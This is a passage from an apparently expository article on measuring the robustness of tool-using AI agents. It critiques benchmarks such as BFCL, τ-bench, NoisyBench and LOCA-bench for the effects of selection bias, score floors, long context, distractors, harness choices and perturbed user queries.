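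A second set of clean runs also provides a null test, a comparison where the true drop is zero. In the invented example, suppose that rerunning the seeds loses seven tasks and gains seven. The six-point drop does not change, but about half of the 28 changes would have happened anyway, so it would be a mistake to attribute all 20 lost tasks to the perturbation.

### Selection bias

Researchers who want a hard test may keep only the variants that some model failed. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of solving each of 200 variants. It fails about 40 on its first run, and the researchers keep those, so its first-run score on the new "hard" set is 0%. On a second run, it would solve about 32 of them. Real variants differ in difficulty, so the ones kept are usually harder, but the filtering model's low score is still partly due to chance.

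Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, proves that a model can't gain from its own vote on which tasks to keep if researchers use the same outputs to filter the tasks and score the models. The model's vote matters only when the other models' votes don't settle whether to keep a task, and the task is then kept if the model fails it and removed if the model solves it. On BigCodeBench, a coding benchmark, a model scored 4.07 points lower on average when it was on an eight-model panel than when an outside model took its place. With 96 models on the panel, the difference was 0.39 points.

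Fresh outputs removed only part of the penalty. When Li scored the models' answers to a differently formatted prompt that was not used in the filtering, the penalty for a panel of eight was still 1.24 points. The filter had evidently picked up some of each model's lasting weaknesses as well as its chance errors. Filtering can also lower the rank of models related to the filtering model. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) reports that a model never rose in the ranking when the filtering model shared its pretrained base.

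Selecting for success causes the opposite error. Keeping only seeds that a model has already solved, as with GPT-4's arithmetic problems, inflates the clean score. Keeping only variants that a strong model solved, to check that they are solvable, inflates that model's variant score. The solution in all these cases is to score with fresh runs and report the filtering models separately.

### Floors and ceilings

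A model that scores 12% can lose at most 12 points, while one that scores 99% may have so much ability to spare that a perturbation barely affects its score. Suppose, as an illustration, that a perturbation cuts every model's odds of success to a third:

| Clean score | Variant score | Absolute drop | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 97.1% | 1.9 points | 2% |
| 90% | 75.0% | 15.0 points | 17% |
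| 50% | 25.0% | 25.0 points | 50% |
| 10% | 3.6% | 6.4 points | 64% |

The perturbation cuts the odds of success by the same factor for all four models, but the middling model looks most fragile by absolute drop and the weakest by relative drop. There is no strong reason to think real perturbations act on the odds this way, but the example shows why it's safest to compare the robustness of models with similar clean scores.

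Scores near the floor can also be poor measures of ability. Li found that 31 weak systems scored between 24.2% and 27.3% on the multiple-choice questions that remained after a filter based on model answers. Guessing gives 25%, and the systems' ranking was close to random. Tool-use benchmarks have a floor above zero when an agent can pass some tasks by doing nothing.

Models with equal scores at a benchmark's ceiling can still differ in capability. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) used a judge model to compare transcripts of tasks that all the compared models had solved. The judge's comparisons predicted performance on harder tasks with about a fifth of the error of a baseline that used only the saturated scores.

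### The Princeton reliability study

These problems are all relevant to the most extensive attempt to score agents for robustness, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), the Princeton study behind the HAL reliability dashboard. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on the 26 clean τ-bench airline tasks and on 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. They ran each task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it.

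Their robustness score is retention with a cap:

R = min(accuracy with the perturbation / baseline accuracy, 1)

The score is calculated separately for rewording, changes in the environment and faults, then averaged. Because it is capped at 1, chance gains can't offset chance losses, so an agent unaffected by the perturbations will still average slightly less than 1.

To reword the tasks, GPT-4o wrote five versions of each in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. On τ-bench, the simulated customer kept this style in later messages. To vary the environment, a program renamed fields and parameters and changed formats, so that a departure time of "14:00:00" became "2:00 PM". The program translated the agent's calls back before running them, so the underlying system stayed the same. On GAIA, these "environment" changes also altered the question, for example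 by adding "please" and removing capital letters.

Rabanser and colleagues found that most models scored near the maximum for faults and environment changes, but their scores for rewording still differed. In a snapshot of the Princeton HAL dashboard for the clean airline tasks, nine of 13 agents scored 1.00, the maximum, for environment changes. Scores for rewording ranged from 0.74 to 1.00, and only the least accurate agent, which solved 32.1% of the tasks, scored 1.00. The most accurate agent scored 0.93, a loss of about one and a half tasks out of 26.

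The high scores for faults are weaker evidence than they appear. The test software gives each call a 20% chance of a fault but, according to the published pseudocode, automatically retries failed calls up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery. The agent therefore receives an error on only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). The environment result is more convincing, at least for renamed fields and new date formats, although the main experiments used only the medium strength.

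Rewording did more harm on GAIA, where Princeton University's *Robustness on GAIA* lists scores from 0.60 to 0.94 for 12 agents. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's limited set of actions limits the damage from a misreading, while on GAIA a misreading can send an agent on a completely different search. This is plausible, but the rewordings may not all be equivalent to the originals. The only filter the paper describes removes versions shorter than ten characters. In one of its examples, the original question is about the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, and the rewording mentions France and Paris, so the agent no longer has to do most of the reasoning. Other rewordings could lose a detail, or lead to a correct answer in a form that the grader rejects.

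The apparent effect of rewording on GAIA also depends on the measure. The four agents with a baseline above 50% all scored between 0.87 and 0.94, so most of the spread comes from the weaker agents, which a relative measure tends to penalize. One agent solved 71.5% of the original tasks and retained 89% of that accuracy after rewording, while another solved 29.9% and retained 70%. The second looks far more fragile by relative accuracy, but rewording cut the odds of success by similar amounts, about 30% for the first agent and 38% for the second.

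## Adding long and distracting context

Longer context is probably the easiest of the four changes to make and the hardest to interpret. Consider the calendar assistant again. Before the request to move the dentist appointment, a researcher could insert 25,000 blank spaces, fifty messages about flat-hunting, or an old conversation in which the user moved a different dentist appointment to a different Friday. All of these make the context longer, but they test different things:

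| Added text | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Blank spaces | Whether length alone does harm |
| Flat-hunting messages | Whether the model can also ignore irrelevant content |
| Old dentist conversation | Whether the model can also tell the right facts from similar ones |

The old conversation is also irrelevant, and it adds tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. A researcher therefore needs a control with the same amount of unrelated text to attribute a drop in performance to the resemblance.

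It also matters where the text goes. If a researcher puts documents or an old chat before the request, every model reads the same material. If the extra text is in the environment, for instance as 300 more calendar events or a folder with hundreds of files, the model sees it only when a tool returns it. An agent that searches for "dentist" may never see the events that fill the context of an agent that lists the whole year. (Long tool lists also add tokens, but they raise a separate problem of choosing the right tool.)

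### Does length alone do harm?

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to isolate the effect of context length. They took short problems and inserted filler between the facts and the question. They also asked the models to recite the facts and the question word for word, to check whether the models could still find them. With essays as filler, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly at 30,000 tokens, yet its accuracy on these problems fell by 24.2%.

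Essays can distract models, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank spaces. Llama and another small open model, Mistral 7B, still lost accuracy on every task. The researchers then hid the filler from the models' attention, the mechanism models use to draw on earlier text. The only difference from the short problem was then the longer distance between the facts and the question. With 30,000 hidden tokens, Llama's score on school arithmetic still fell from 86.1% to 66.5%.

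Larger commercial models did better. With 30,000 blank spaces, GPT-4o lost seven points on arithmetic and one on the multiple-choice questions, while Gemini 2.0 gained six points on arithmetic. The results for Claude are hard to believe. Its reported loss of 67.6 points on the multiple-choice questions would leave it at 14.6%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, so Claude may have refused to answer or answered in a format the grader rejected.

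These models are old and none of them called tools. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan et al., 2026) reports a more recent comparison, using 100 questions about sets of documents averaging roughly 100,000 tokens. GPT 5.6 Sol answered 82% correctly with all the documents in its context and 83% when it searched them and read only selected passages. The older Claude Opus 4.5 scored 65% with all the documents and 84% with search. Searching also gives a model more steps to work on the problem, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length. But it suggests that 100,000 tokens of ordinary documents barely lower the accuracy of at least one strong recent model.

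### BFCL's long-context category

Version 3 of BFCL brought this way of hardening tasks to a widely used benchmark. It has 200 multi-turn conversations in its base category, in which a user asks an agent to manage files, trade shares, start a car or book a flight. Three further categories of 200 tasks each change the same scenarios:

- **Missing function:** a function that the agent needs is absent from the tool list for one turn and appears in the next.
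- **Missing parameter:** the user leaves out a necessary value, such as which share to buy, and supplies it in the next turn.
- **Long context:** the environment holds much more data than the task needs.

EvalScope's *bfcl v3*, a documentation page for testing software, reports almost the same average prompt length for the base and long-context categories (803.33 and 803.29). The extra text must therefore come from the environment, for example when the agent lists a crowded folder.

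*Synthesize and Reward* gives scores by category for four small models before any extra training:

| Model | Base | Long context | Missing parameter | Missing function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-4.1-8B | 44.5% | 39.5% | 26.0% | 23.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 30.5% | 22.5% | 19.5% | 31.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.5% | 23.0% | 14.5% | 14.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.0% | 11.0% | 10.0% | 14.5% |

Long context lowered these models' scores by between half a point and eight points. *PROOF-Gen* (2026), a paper on training data, used 60 tasks per category and found losses of about two points for both a Gemma and a Qwen model.

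Drops this small may have little to do with how the models handle context. Liu and Han (2026), in *Asking Earns Nothing*, checked suspicious answer keys by hand and found 12 bad ones in the long-context category and five in the base category. That difference alone could produce a drop of 3.5 points. The harness can have an even larger effect. When Liu and Han ran gemma-4-31B-it with a limit of 32,000 tokens, 38 of the 200 long-context conversations exceeded it and counted as failures. *CAREFUL-Bench* (2026), which used a limit of up to 65,536 tokens, reports between one and 62 aborted conversations per open model. It also reports that 22 to 147 of the 800 multi-turn results changed between runs under conditions that made no difference to the task.

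Conversations in this category are no longer very long for stronger models. When Belcak and colleagues ran it in their own harness, the median conversation had 12,500 tokens with Claude Opus 4.5 and 7,200 with GPT 5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 62.0% of the tasks and GPT 5.6 Sol solved 39.5%. Related GPT models also score poorly on BFCL's shorter conversations, so GPT 5.6 Sol's low score should not be read as a weakness in handling long context. Liu and Han measured 34.0% for gpt-5.4 over all four categories, and 39.1% on 151 of the base tasks.

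Much of the reason is that BFCL's user is scripted and never answers the model's questions. The model fails the task if it makes no tool call in a turn where the answer key has one. Liu and Han added a short instruction telling gpt-5.4 to act without asking questions or refusing, and its score on base tasks rose by 23.5 points.

This also makes the missing-function and missing-parameter categories hard to interpret. In Liu and Han's matched tasks, Qwen3.6-27B's score fell from 77.5% with complete information to 58.7% when a function or value was missing for a turn. Patil and colleagues intended the model to ask for what is missing, but the grader skips the turn in which it should ask. A model that instead guesses which share to buy can pass if the guess does no lasting damage.

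Liu and Han therefore checked whether models tried to change anything in that turn. gpt-5.4 acted in 83.4% of the complete turns and held back in 78.0% of the incomplete ones, making it the best of seven models at deciding whether to act. It ranked sixth on the same tasks by the official score. Papers such as *Terrarium* (2026) report BFCL's overall multi-turn score, which averages the four categories and so combines tolerance of long context with a skill that the grader doesn't check.

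### Irrelevant and misleading text

Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of unwanted text more directly in *Lost in the Noise*. Their benchmark, NoisyBench, covers eleven datasets in question answering with retrieved documents, reasoning, alignment and tool use. The two tool-use datasets are τ-bench's retail and airline tasks. Each of the eleven datasets has four settings: clean, with a random document, with a random chat history, and with a "hard negative", a distractor that a language model wrote to resemble the question. They removed 2.7% of the data, partly to exclude distractors that helped with the task, which left 2,766 examples per setting.

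Gemini 2.5 Pro's results were:

| Setting | Average of 11 datasets | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 77.8 | 74.8 | 52.0 |
| Random document | 70.8 | 70.4 | 40.0 |
| Random chat | 62.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| Hard negative | 48.0 | 25.2 | 44.0 |

The averages exaggerate the losses in what looks like a steady decline from unrelated to misleading text. Lee and colleagues used the harmonic mean, which gives extra weight to the lowest scores. With the ordinary mean, Gemini's score falls from 80.2 to 57.0, a relative drop of 29% instead of 38%. The choice matters even more for the paper's headline figure, a drop of up to 80%, which comes from a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Its retail score fell from 10.2 to 0.8, which pulled down its harmonic mean, while its ordinary mean fell by 45%.

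The distractors also affected retail and airline tasks differently. In retail, the random document barely lowered Gemini's score, while the random chat nearly halved it, possibly because an unrelated document is easy to ignore but an earlier chat can look like part of the current conversation with the customer. In airline, all three distractors lowered the score by eight to twelve points, and the hard negative did the least harm. The airline results are weaker evidence because they cover only 50 tasks, so the gap between 40.0 and 44.0 is two tasks. Of those 50, 24 are the faulty ones that Princeton's HAL leaderboard leaves out of its clean subset. Agents can also pass some airline tasks by changing nothing, which may protect a confused agent's score.

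I'm also cautious about the retail result for hard negatives. Six of the seven models scored between 20.0 and 26.3, though their clean scores ranged from 48.7 to 74.8. If the distractors were testing robustness, we might expect stronger models to keep more of their advantage. Such similar scores could instead mean that the distractors ruined about the same tasks for every model. Because τ-bench's simulated customer reveals the request bit by bit, a distractor based on the customer's instructions could look like a second, conflicting request, and an agent that acted on it would change the database and fail. Reading the failed conversations would show whether this happened.

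Lee and colleagues also gave models tools such as a retriever and a calculator. The tools raised scores on clean tasks, but on tasks with distractors, the agents did worse than the same models without tools. They suggest that agents accept what tools return, so an early mistake causes errors in later steps.

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tools All We Need?*, reach a similar conclusion, but their numbers point to another cause. They added four types of distractor to arithmetic and question-answering problems, calling the result Sem-Distractor. The types are background on the same topic, paraphrases of the facts, similar facts about other people or things, and hedging words such as "reportedly". They then compared models that reasoned in text with the same models using tools, which for arithmetic meant a calculator:

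| Model and method | No distractor | Range with the four distractors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, reasoning | 93.2% | 89.2–91.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, calculator | 75.4% | 76.0–77.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 94.0% | 89.4–92.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, calculator | 77.6% | 73.2–77.6% |

The calculator agents did much worse, but they were already 16 to 18 points behind without any distractors. GPT-4.1-mini's calculator scores even rose slightly when Zhang and colleagues added distractors. They are right that tool use lowered scores here, but the distractors didn't cause most of the gap.

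Zhang and colleagues switched on the parts of the tool set-up one at a time to find out which lowered the score. For GPT-4.1-mini, writing in a function-calling format without any tools lowered it by 4.0 points. Letting the model call a dummy calculator that returned nothing useful lowered it by another 37.9, and making the calculator work raised it by 27.8. Zhang and colleagues attribute the 37.9 points to the tool protocol. But a calculator that never gives an answer could lower the score by itself, so the net loss of 10.2 points from adding a working calculator seems a fairer estimate of the protocol's effect.

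This is one more reason to run seeds and variants in the same harness. A researcher who compared clean scores from plain reasoning with distractor scores from an agent would attribute the loss to the distractors, when most of it comes from the harness.

### Longer tool results and larger environments

Agents in real systems get much of their context from tools. In *LongFuncEval*, Kate, Pedapati and colleagues (2025) tested this separately from other sources of length. The study has three arms:

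| What grows | Range | Reported loss |
|---|---|---|
| Tool catalogue | 8,000 to 120,000 tokens | 7.6% to 85.6%, excluding Mistral-Large |
| A single tool's response | 10,000 to 80,000 tokens | 7% to about 91% |
| Conversation | 10,000 to 80,000 tokens | 13% to 40% |

The response arm uses real output from five booking services and 566 questions written about it. Some questions ask for a single value, such as the cleanliness rating of a particular car. Others require filtering or combining records, for example to find the cheapest car. As responses grew, GPT-4o lost the least accuracy, about 7%, and Mistral-Large lost the most.

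Only the first type of question takes the same amount of work as the response gets longer. A given car's rating is the same whether the response lists 20 cars or 200, but finding the cheapest of 200 takes many more comparisons. Part of the loss may therefore come from the bigger task rather than the longer context. The models also date from around 2024, so the size of their losses is a poor guide to current systems.

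*LOCA-bench* applies the same idea to whole environments and newer models. Zeng, Huang and He (2026), in *LOCA-bench*, adapted 15 tasks from Toolathlon and built local imitations of services such as email, calendars and online shops. In one task, the agent collects final exam dates from a course website and emails and enters them in a spreadsheet. A program can generate the same task with a handful of courses or a great many, and add announcements that don't matter. A script then calls the tools and counts the tokens in all the output that an agent would need to read. Zeng and colleagues set this total at seven levels from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens, with five versions of every task at each level, giving 525 in all. Some of the results:

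| Model | 8K | 32K | 128K | 256K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.0% | 84.0% | 34.0% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.2 (medium effort) | 72.0% | 60.0% | 38.7% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.0% | 40.0% | 21.3% | 17.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (thinking) | 78.7% | 61.3% | 10.7% | 6.7% |

These are some of the largest drops for any perturbation of tool-use tasks, and they change the comparison between models. Claude led GPT-5.2 by 24 points at 8,000 tokens, but at 128,000 the lead had disappeared. (The paper gives Claude an average of 68.1%, but this leaves out the 256,000-token level. With it, the average is 60.5%.)

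The failed attempts suggest several reasons. In one, an agent searching a shop for products that met certain criteria fetched the first 100, found no matches and stopped, although the shop had more than 200. In another, an agent read a machine's vibration value correctly as 1.61 and later wrote down 2.46. Agents also forgot instructions and, for instance, renamed columns they had been told to leave alone. Beyond 96,000 tokens, most models stopped making more tool calls even though there was more to read.

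In LOCA-bench, the amount of work grows with the context, although Zeng and colleagues describe the underlying task as fixed. The instructions stay the same, but more courses mean more exams to record, and a single mistake fails the task. If an agent handled each exam correctly 99% of the time, regardless of context length, it would complete a ten-exam task about 90% of the time and a hundred-exam task only about 37% of the time. LOCA-bench therefore measures how well agents cope with larger jobs, which is useful, but its results don't show how much of the drop in performance comes from context length. A version that added only irrelevant courses and emails, with the number of exams held constant, would give a better estimate of that effect.

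The size of a model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can take in at once, also affects the results. DeepSeek's window held 130,000 tokens and Claude's 200,000. When a conversation exceeded the limit, the software dropped the oldest text, and agents had to repeat calls to recover what they had lost. At the highest level, the whole environment wouldn't have fit in either model's window, even if the agent had wasted no tokens.

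### How much context management recovers

A developer can object that an agent doesn't have to keep all this context. The harness can delete old tool results, have the model summarise its progress, or let it keep notes in a file. It can also let the model write a short program that calls the tools and returns only the final result, so that 200 product records never enter the context. If such measures remove the drop in performance, the cause was a poor harness rather than a fragile model.

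Zeng and colleagues tested this at 128,000 tokens. Letting models write programs helped most consistently, raising GPT-5.2's score from 38.7% to 49.3% and DeepSeek's from 10.7% to 24.0%. Gemini's score rose most, from 21.3% to 33.3%, when the harness reported how much context was left, but the same change cut DeepSeek's score to 4.0%.

These gains are large, but for the four models in the table above, the best measure recovered only a fifth to a third of the loss since the 8,000-token level. Even this may overstate the effect of a shorter context, because a program that loops through every page of products also prevents the agent from stopping after the first page.

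Claude's score varied widely with the harness. At 128,000 tokens it scored 26.7% with Anthropic's agent software, 34.0% with the basic harness, 40.0% with Zeng and colleagues' version of program writing and 49.3% with Anthropic's own version. This 22.6-point range is wider than the gap between the best and worst of the three commercial models in the basic harness. Claude scored lowest with Anthropic's agent software partly because it delegated work to subagents without giving them the tools they needed.

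Belcak and colleagues are more optimistic. They used compaction, in which the model writes a brief with the task, its plans and the facts it still needs once the conversation passes a set length. The harness then starts a new conversation from that brief. On BFCL's long-context tasks, this made almost no difference:

| Limit on context | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT 5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| No compaction | 62.0% | 39.5% |
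| 24,000 tokens | 64.0% | 39.0% |
| 16,000 tokens | 61.5% | 39.0% |
| 12,000 tokens | 62.5% | 39.5% |

Belcak and colleagues take results like these as evidence that agents don't need long contexts. The results also suggest that context length isn't why these models fail on the benchmark, since keeping the context short doesn't help. On τ²-Bench, too, Opus stayed within about a point of its original 79.3% with every context limit the researchers tried.

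The reported gains are much larger on tests with very long documents. On RULER, a synthetic test, recall rose from 62.5% to 95.7% for Opus and from 65.5% to 96.4% for GPT 5.6 Sol when the models could search the text instead of receiving it all at once. Some of the improvement probably comes from having access to the whole text. The inputs had 256,000 or 500,000 tokens, and Opus can take only 200,000. GPT's window is large enough, but the two baseline runs used almost the same number of input tokens, so GPT may not have received the full documents either.

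Compaction also depends on how well the model writes its briefs. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, the open model Qwen 3 Coder Next's score on a coding benchmark fell from 53.0% to 3.6%, mostly because its wordy style left too little room for progress between briefs.

These measures seem less likely to help with misleading text. Lee and colleagues found that neither prompting nor context engineering made models robust on NoisyBench. A summary keeps whatever the model treats as important, so if the model treats the old dentist conversation as the current request, the summary will include the wrong Friday. Training helped more. When they rewarded a small model, Qwen3-4B, both for correct answers and for identifying the useful information in its reasoning, its average score with hard negatives rose from 24.6 to 33.4. On the retail tasks, though, rewarding correct answers alone worked just as well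 (23.1 against 22.4).

A robustness test with long context measures the model and the harness together, and testing in only one harness can't separate their effects. The best solution is to run both the seeds and the variants in a basic harness and in the one developers would use, and to report the token limit, what happens when a conversation exceeds it, and how many attempts ended that way. If the drop appears only in the basic harness, developers can avoid it without changing the model. If it appears in both, as most of the loss on LOCA-bench did, the model or the size of the task is the more likely cause.

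## Perturbing the user's query

Unlike adding long context, perturbing the query changes the user's request, which can change what the agent ought to do. A typo doesn't change the correct call. But if the user leaves out a detail, the agent may need to ask for it, and if the user changes their mind, the task has a new goal.

It makes sense to group query perturbations by the right response and to grade each group differently. The calendar assistant's user, for instance, wants to move a dentist appointment from 3 pm on Thursday 10 December to 10 am on Friday 11 December:

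| Perturbation | What the user writes | Right response | Fitting grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typo or paraphrase | "Cna you shift Thursday's 3 o'clock dentist to ten on Friday morning?" | Move it to Friday at 10 am | Compares the final calendar with the original answer key |
| Missing or contradictory detail | "Move my dentist appointment to 10 am on Friday the 12th" | Ask which day the user means, then move it | Checks that the agent asks about the date before changing anything, and that the final calendar fits the user's reply |
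| Change of mind | "Move my dentist appointment to 10 am on Friday. Actually, make that 11." | Move it to Friday at 11 am | Compares the final calendar with a new answer key |

Grading a clarifying question properly requires a person or a simulated user who can answer it.

The same type of edit can produce perturbations in either group. If the user leaves out the dentist appointment's current time, Thursday at 3 pm, the correct call stays the same because the agent can find the only dentist appointment in the calendar, but no tool can supply the new time if the user omits that. Average scores can also mix the groups. For example, the user noise that Wang, Chen and colleagues add in AgentNoiseBench includes both redundant information, which the agent can ignore, and contradictions, which it may have to ask about.

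### Paraphrases and incomplete answer keys

In *On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling*, Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor (2025) tested paraphrases and extra tools separately on the same 200 single-turn BFCL tasks. Llama 3.1 70B reworded each request and had to preserve its meaning and values. One of the researchers read 50 of the paraphrases and found no errors.

The extra-tools test keeps the original requests but lengthens the tool list from an average of 2.7 tools to 5.6. To create the new tools, Llama wrote related requests, another model wrote a tool for each, and a filter removed tools that did the same job as an original one. In one task, the user asks for the most points a player has scored in an NBA game, and the added tools cover career points and historical records.

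BFCL's usual grader compared each call with the answer key. The relative drops are in brackets:

| Model | Original | Paraphrased | More tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 97.5% | 85.0% (13%) | 96.5% (1%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 96.5% | 82.5% (15%) | 92.5% (4%) |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 96.5% | 83.5% (14%) | 95.0% (2%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.5% | 78.5% (17%) | 90.5% (4%) |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 94.5% | 77.0% (19%) | 87.0% (8%) |
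| GPT-4o-mini | 92.5% | 76.5% (17%) | 87.0% (6%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91.5% | 84.5% (8%) | 89.0% (3%) |
| o1-mini | 90.5% | 77.0% (15%) | 88.5% (2%) |

Paraphrasing the requests lowered scores much more than doubling the number of tools, which is surprising because a paraphrase preserves the meaning. The main reason seems to be that the answer key rejects some reasonable answers. For example, one request asks for the humidity in "Miami,Florida" over the next seven days, and the key accepts "Miami", "Miami, Florida" or "FL" as the location, even though "FL" alone means the whole state. The paraphrase says "Miami,FL" instead, so models wrote "Miami, FL", which the key doesn't accept.

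Many of the paraphrases changed names in this way, and 70% to 90% of the errors were mismatched parameter values. Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor conclude that the grader caused most of the failures. This is plausible, but they didn't regrade the answers, and a mismatch can also be a real mistake, such as the wrong number of days.

Llama 3.1 70B failed 35 of the 200 paraphrased tasks. If 70% to 90% of those failures were mismatches, all caused by errors in the answer key, its true score would be about 95% to 98%, close to its original 96.5%. If the key caused none of them, the true drop would be the full 14 points. Some paraphrases may also be faulty, since finding no errors in a sample of 50 is compatible with an error rate of up to about 6%, or 12 tasks.

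Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor suggest comparing values by meaning instead of by exact text. This would accept "Miami, FL", but a loose comparison might also accept "Portland, Maine" when the user meant Portland, Oregon. It seems safer to read the mismatches, add every reasonable value to the answer key, and regrade the original and paraphrased tasks.

The errors with extra tools were more varied. Models chose the wrong tool, filled in the wrong values or made two calls instead of one. One agent, asked for Manchester United's ranking in the Premier League, fetched the whole league table instead of using the tool for a single team. The grader counted this as a failure, although the table would contain the answer, so incomplete answer keys may have inflated these drops too. In a few cases, a model passed a task with the extra tools that it had failed without them, so the drops are net figures,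 and Qwen's 1% drop is a net loss of two tasks.

### Rewording that leaves names and numbers alone

A later study, *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), also found that changes to the query lower scores on average, but the losses from paraphrasing were smaller. Typos lowered scores by 3 to 13 points, with an average of about 8. Paraphrases ranged from a one-point gain to a loss of 8.5 points, with an average loss of about 2, compared with about 14 for the eight models above in the BFCL study. The paper reports that noisy text lowered each of 21 models' scores by less than five points overall, but that figure averages the two query changes with two rewordings of the tool documentation, which made little difference.

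An important difference is that Zhou and colleagues told the paraphrasing model not to change places, names, numbers or dates. We would expect this result if incomplete answer keys caused most of the earlier drop.

However, the comparison doesn't prove it, because only 32 of the 199 tasks came from BFCL and the models were different. They were mostly small open models, with clean scores between 52% and 78%. The study shows that these models cope well with rewording when the names and numbers stay the same, but not how often a stronger model makes a real mistake when "Florida" becomes "FL". Running the same models on the same BFCL tasks, with and without changes to the names, would help settle this.

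The larger loss from typos may also come partly from grading. Zhou and colleagues' instructions also ruled out typos in names, but a check of 50 examples found one with a patient called "Jonh" and a doctor called "Smmith". Some arguments, such as the text of a diary entry, come straight from the request, so a model that copies a misspelling can fail an exact match. It isn't always clear what the model should do instead. Correcting "teh" is safe, but an agent registering a patient should perhaps ask how to spell the name, even though the original task had one correct call.

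Zheng and colleagues found a bigger effect in ToolRobustBench, where "user-intent" perturbations lowered the average success rate of seven models from 97.9% to 77.3%. The drop is averaged over a family of changes, so it isn't directly comparable with the effect of paraphrasing alone.

### Missing details

Xiong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains*, studied what models do when a request lacks a value that a tool needs. They collected 600 runs for each of four models, used the original calls as the answer key, and then removed the first or last detail from the user's request. In other tests they added irrelevant details that resembled the real ones, or changed the format of what the tools returned. The table gives the share of cases in which a model called a tool with a value that didn't fit the task:

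| Model | Field names in tool results reformatted | Irrelevant details added | First detail removed | Last detail removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 19.0% | 20.7% | 58.2% | 58.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20.2% | 19.5% | 51.3% | 50.5% |
| ToolLLaMA-v2 | 0.7% | 4.2% | 55.2% | 55.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Plus | 6.8% | 11.7% | 41.7% | 44.3% |

Reformatting the field names, for instance in camel case, removes no information, so the error rate after this change roughly indicates how often the models would have gone wrong anyway. The two GPT models went wrong in about one case in five, and adding irrelevant details barely changed that. Removing a detail raised the error rate by 30 to 55 percentage points.

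The models rarely left the missing value blank. The share of calls with too little information was at most about five percentage points higher than with reformatted field names. Xiong and colleagues conclude that models use their ability to generate text to make up the missing values.

That behavior is worrying, but the failure rates are harder to interpret. The answer key still contained the original value, which the agent often couldn't know and couldn't ask the user for, because the test was single-turn. Some deletions were also harmless. Removing "ja" from "Japanese language (ja)" didn't matter, and models sometimes found a missing value with another tool.

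An older benchmark, NoisyToolBench, did let the agent ask the user questions. To build it, Wang, Shi and colleagues (*Learning to Ask*, 2024) had ten volunteers write 1,000 requests for 100 real tools and sorted the flawed requests into four kinds. They then edited 200 clear requests by hand to add these flaws, and wrote down the question the agent should ask, the user's answer and the correct calls.

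The grader checks whether the agent asks the expected question and then whether it makes the right calls. If the agent's question is similar enough to the expected one, a program gives the prepared answer; otherwise, the program replies that it can't help. The automatic verdicts matched human ones in 90% of 50 sampled cases.

Agents often failed to ask, but a prompt that told them to check for problems first made a large difference. For requests that no available tool can fulfil, the right response is to say so:

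| Flaw | Share of flawed requests | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, told to check | o3-mini | o3-mini, told to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | 56.0% | 52% | 90% | 0% | 78% |
| Several possible meanings | 11.3% | 18% | 80% | 0% | 76% |
| Wrong information | 17.3% | 12% | 60% | 0% | 58% |
| Beyond the tools' abilities | 15.3% | 10% | 92% | 0% | 40% |

o3-mini never asked by default, yet it could identify most of the problems once the prompt told it to look. Its low default score therefore reflects a habit more than a lack of ability, and the habit depends on the harness. Asking the right question didn't guarantee success, though. With the new prompt, GPT-4o made the correct calls for only 58% of the requests with missing information, up from 48%.

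An agent that always asked could do well on this benchmark, because every request has a flaw. Wang, Shi and colleagues also ran their prompt on clear requests and report that it did no harm. A test that mixed clear and flawed requests would be better, since an agent should know both when to ask and when to act. Some of the flaws are also debatable. One request is for the director of "The Matrix", and the agent is supposed to ask for clarification because there are several versions. Most users would probably prefer an answer about the 1999 film.

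BFCL's missing-parameter category has the opposite problem, since its grader skips the turn in which the model should ask.

### Changes of mind

When a user changes their mind, the grader needs a new answer key, and the agent may need new tools. *HammerBench* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which uses conversations with a phone assistant, calls the change an "argument shift" if the available tools can still handle the request and an "intent shift" if they can't.

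In one argument shift, a user asking about train tickets gives Washington as the destination and immediately corrects it to Boston, so the agent should search only for Boston. In another, the user asks about Hoboken after the agent has searched for Boston, so the agent should make a second search with the new destination but the same date and seat class. These cases need different answer keys, although both users changed the destination.

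In an intent shift, the user suddenly asks for something unrelated, such as setting an alarm. The agent should output a marker that ends the session, so the software can restart with suitable tools. This is reasonable for an assistant that loads a few tools at a time. But if the agent already has an alarm tool, it should set the alarm, and a grader should not fail it for omitting the marker.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues score each turn separately, which helps to show whether an agent first went wrong when the user changed their mind or earlier. They report that models had considerable trouble keeping track of changed values. Their 1,098 intent shifts are somewhat artificial, because they made them by replacing a random user reply with a request for a different function. Real users more often have a reason to change course, such as a sold-out train, which would give the agent more context.

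### Non-ideal users

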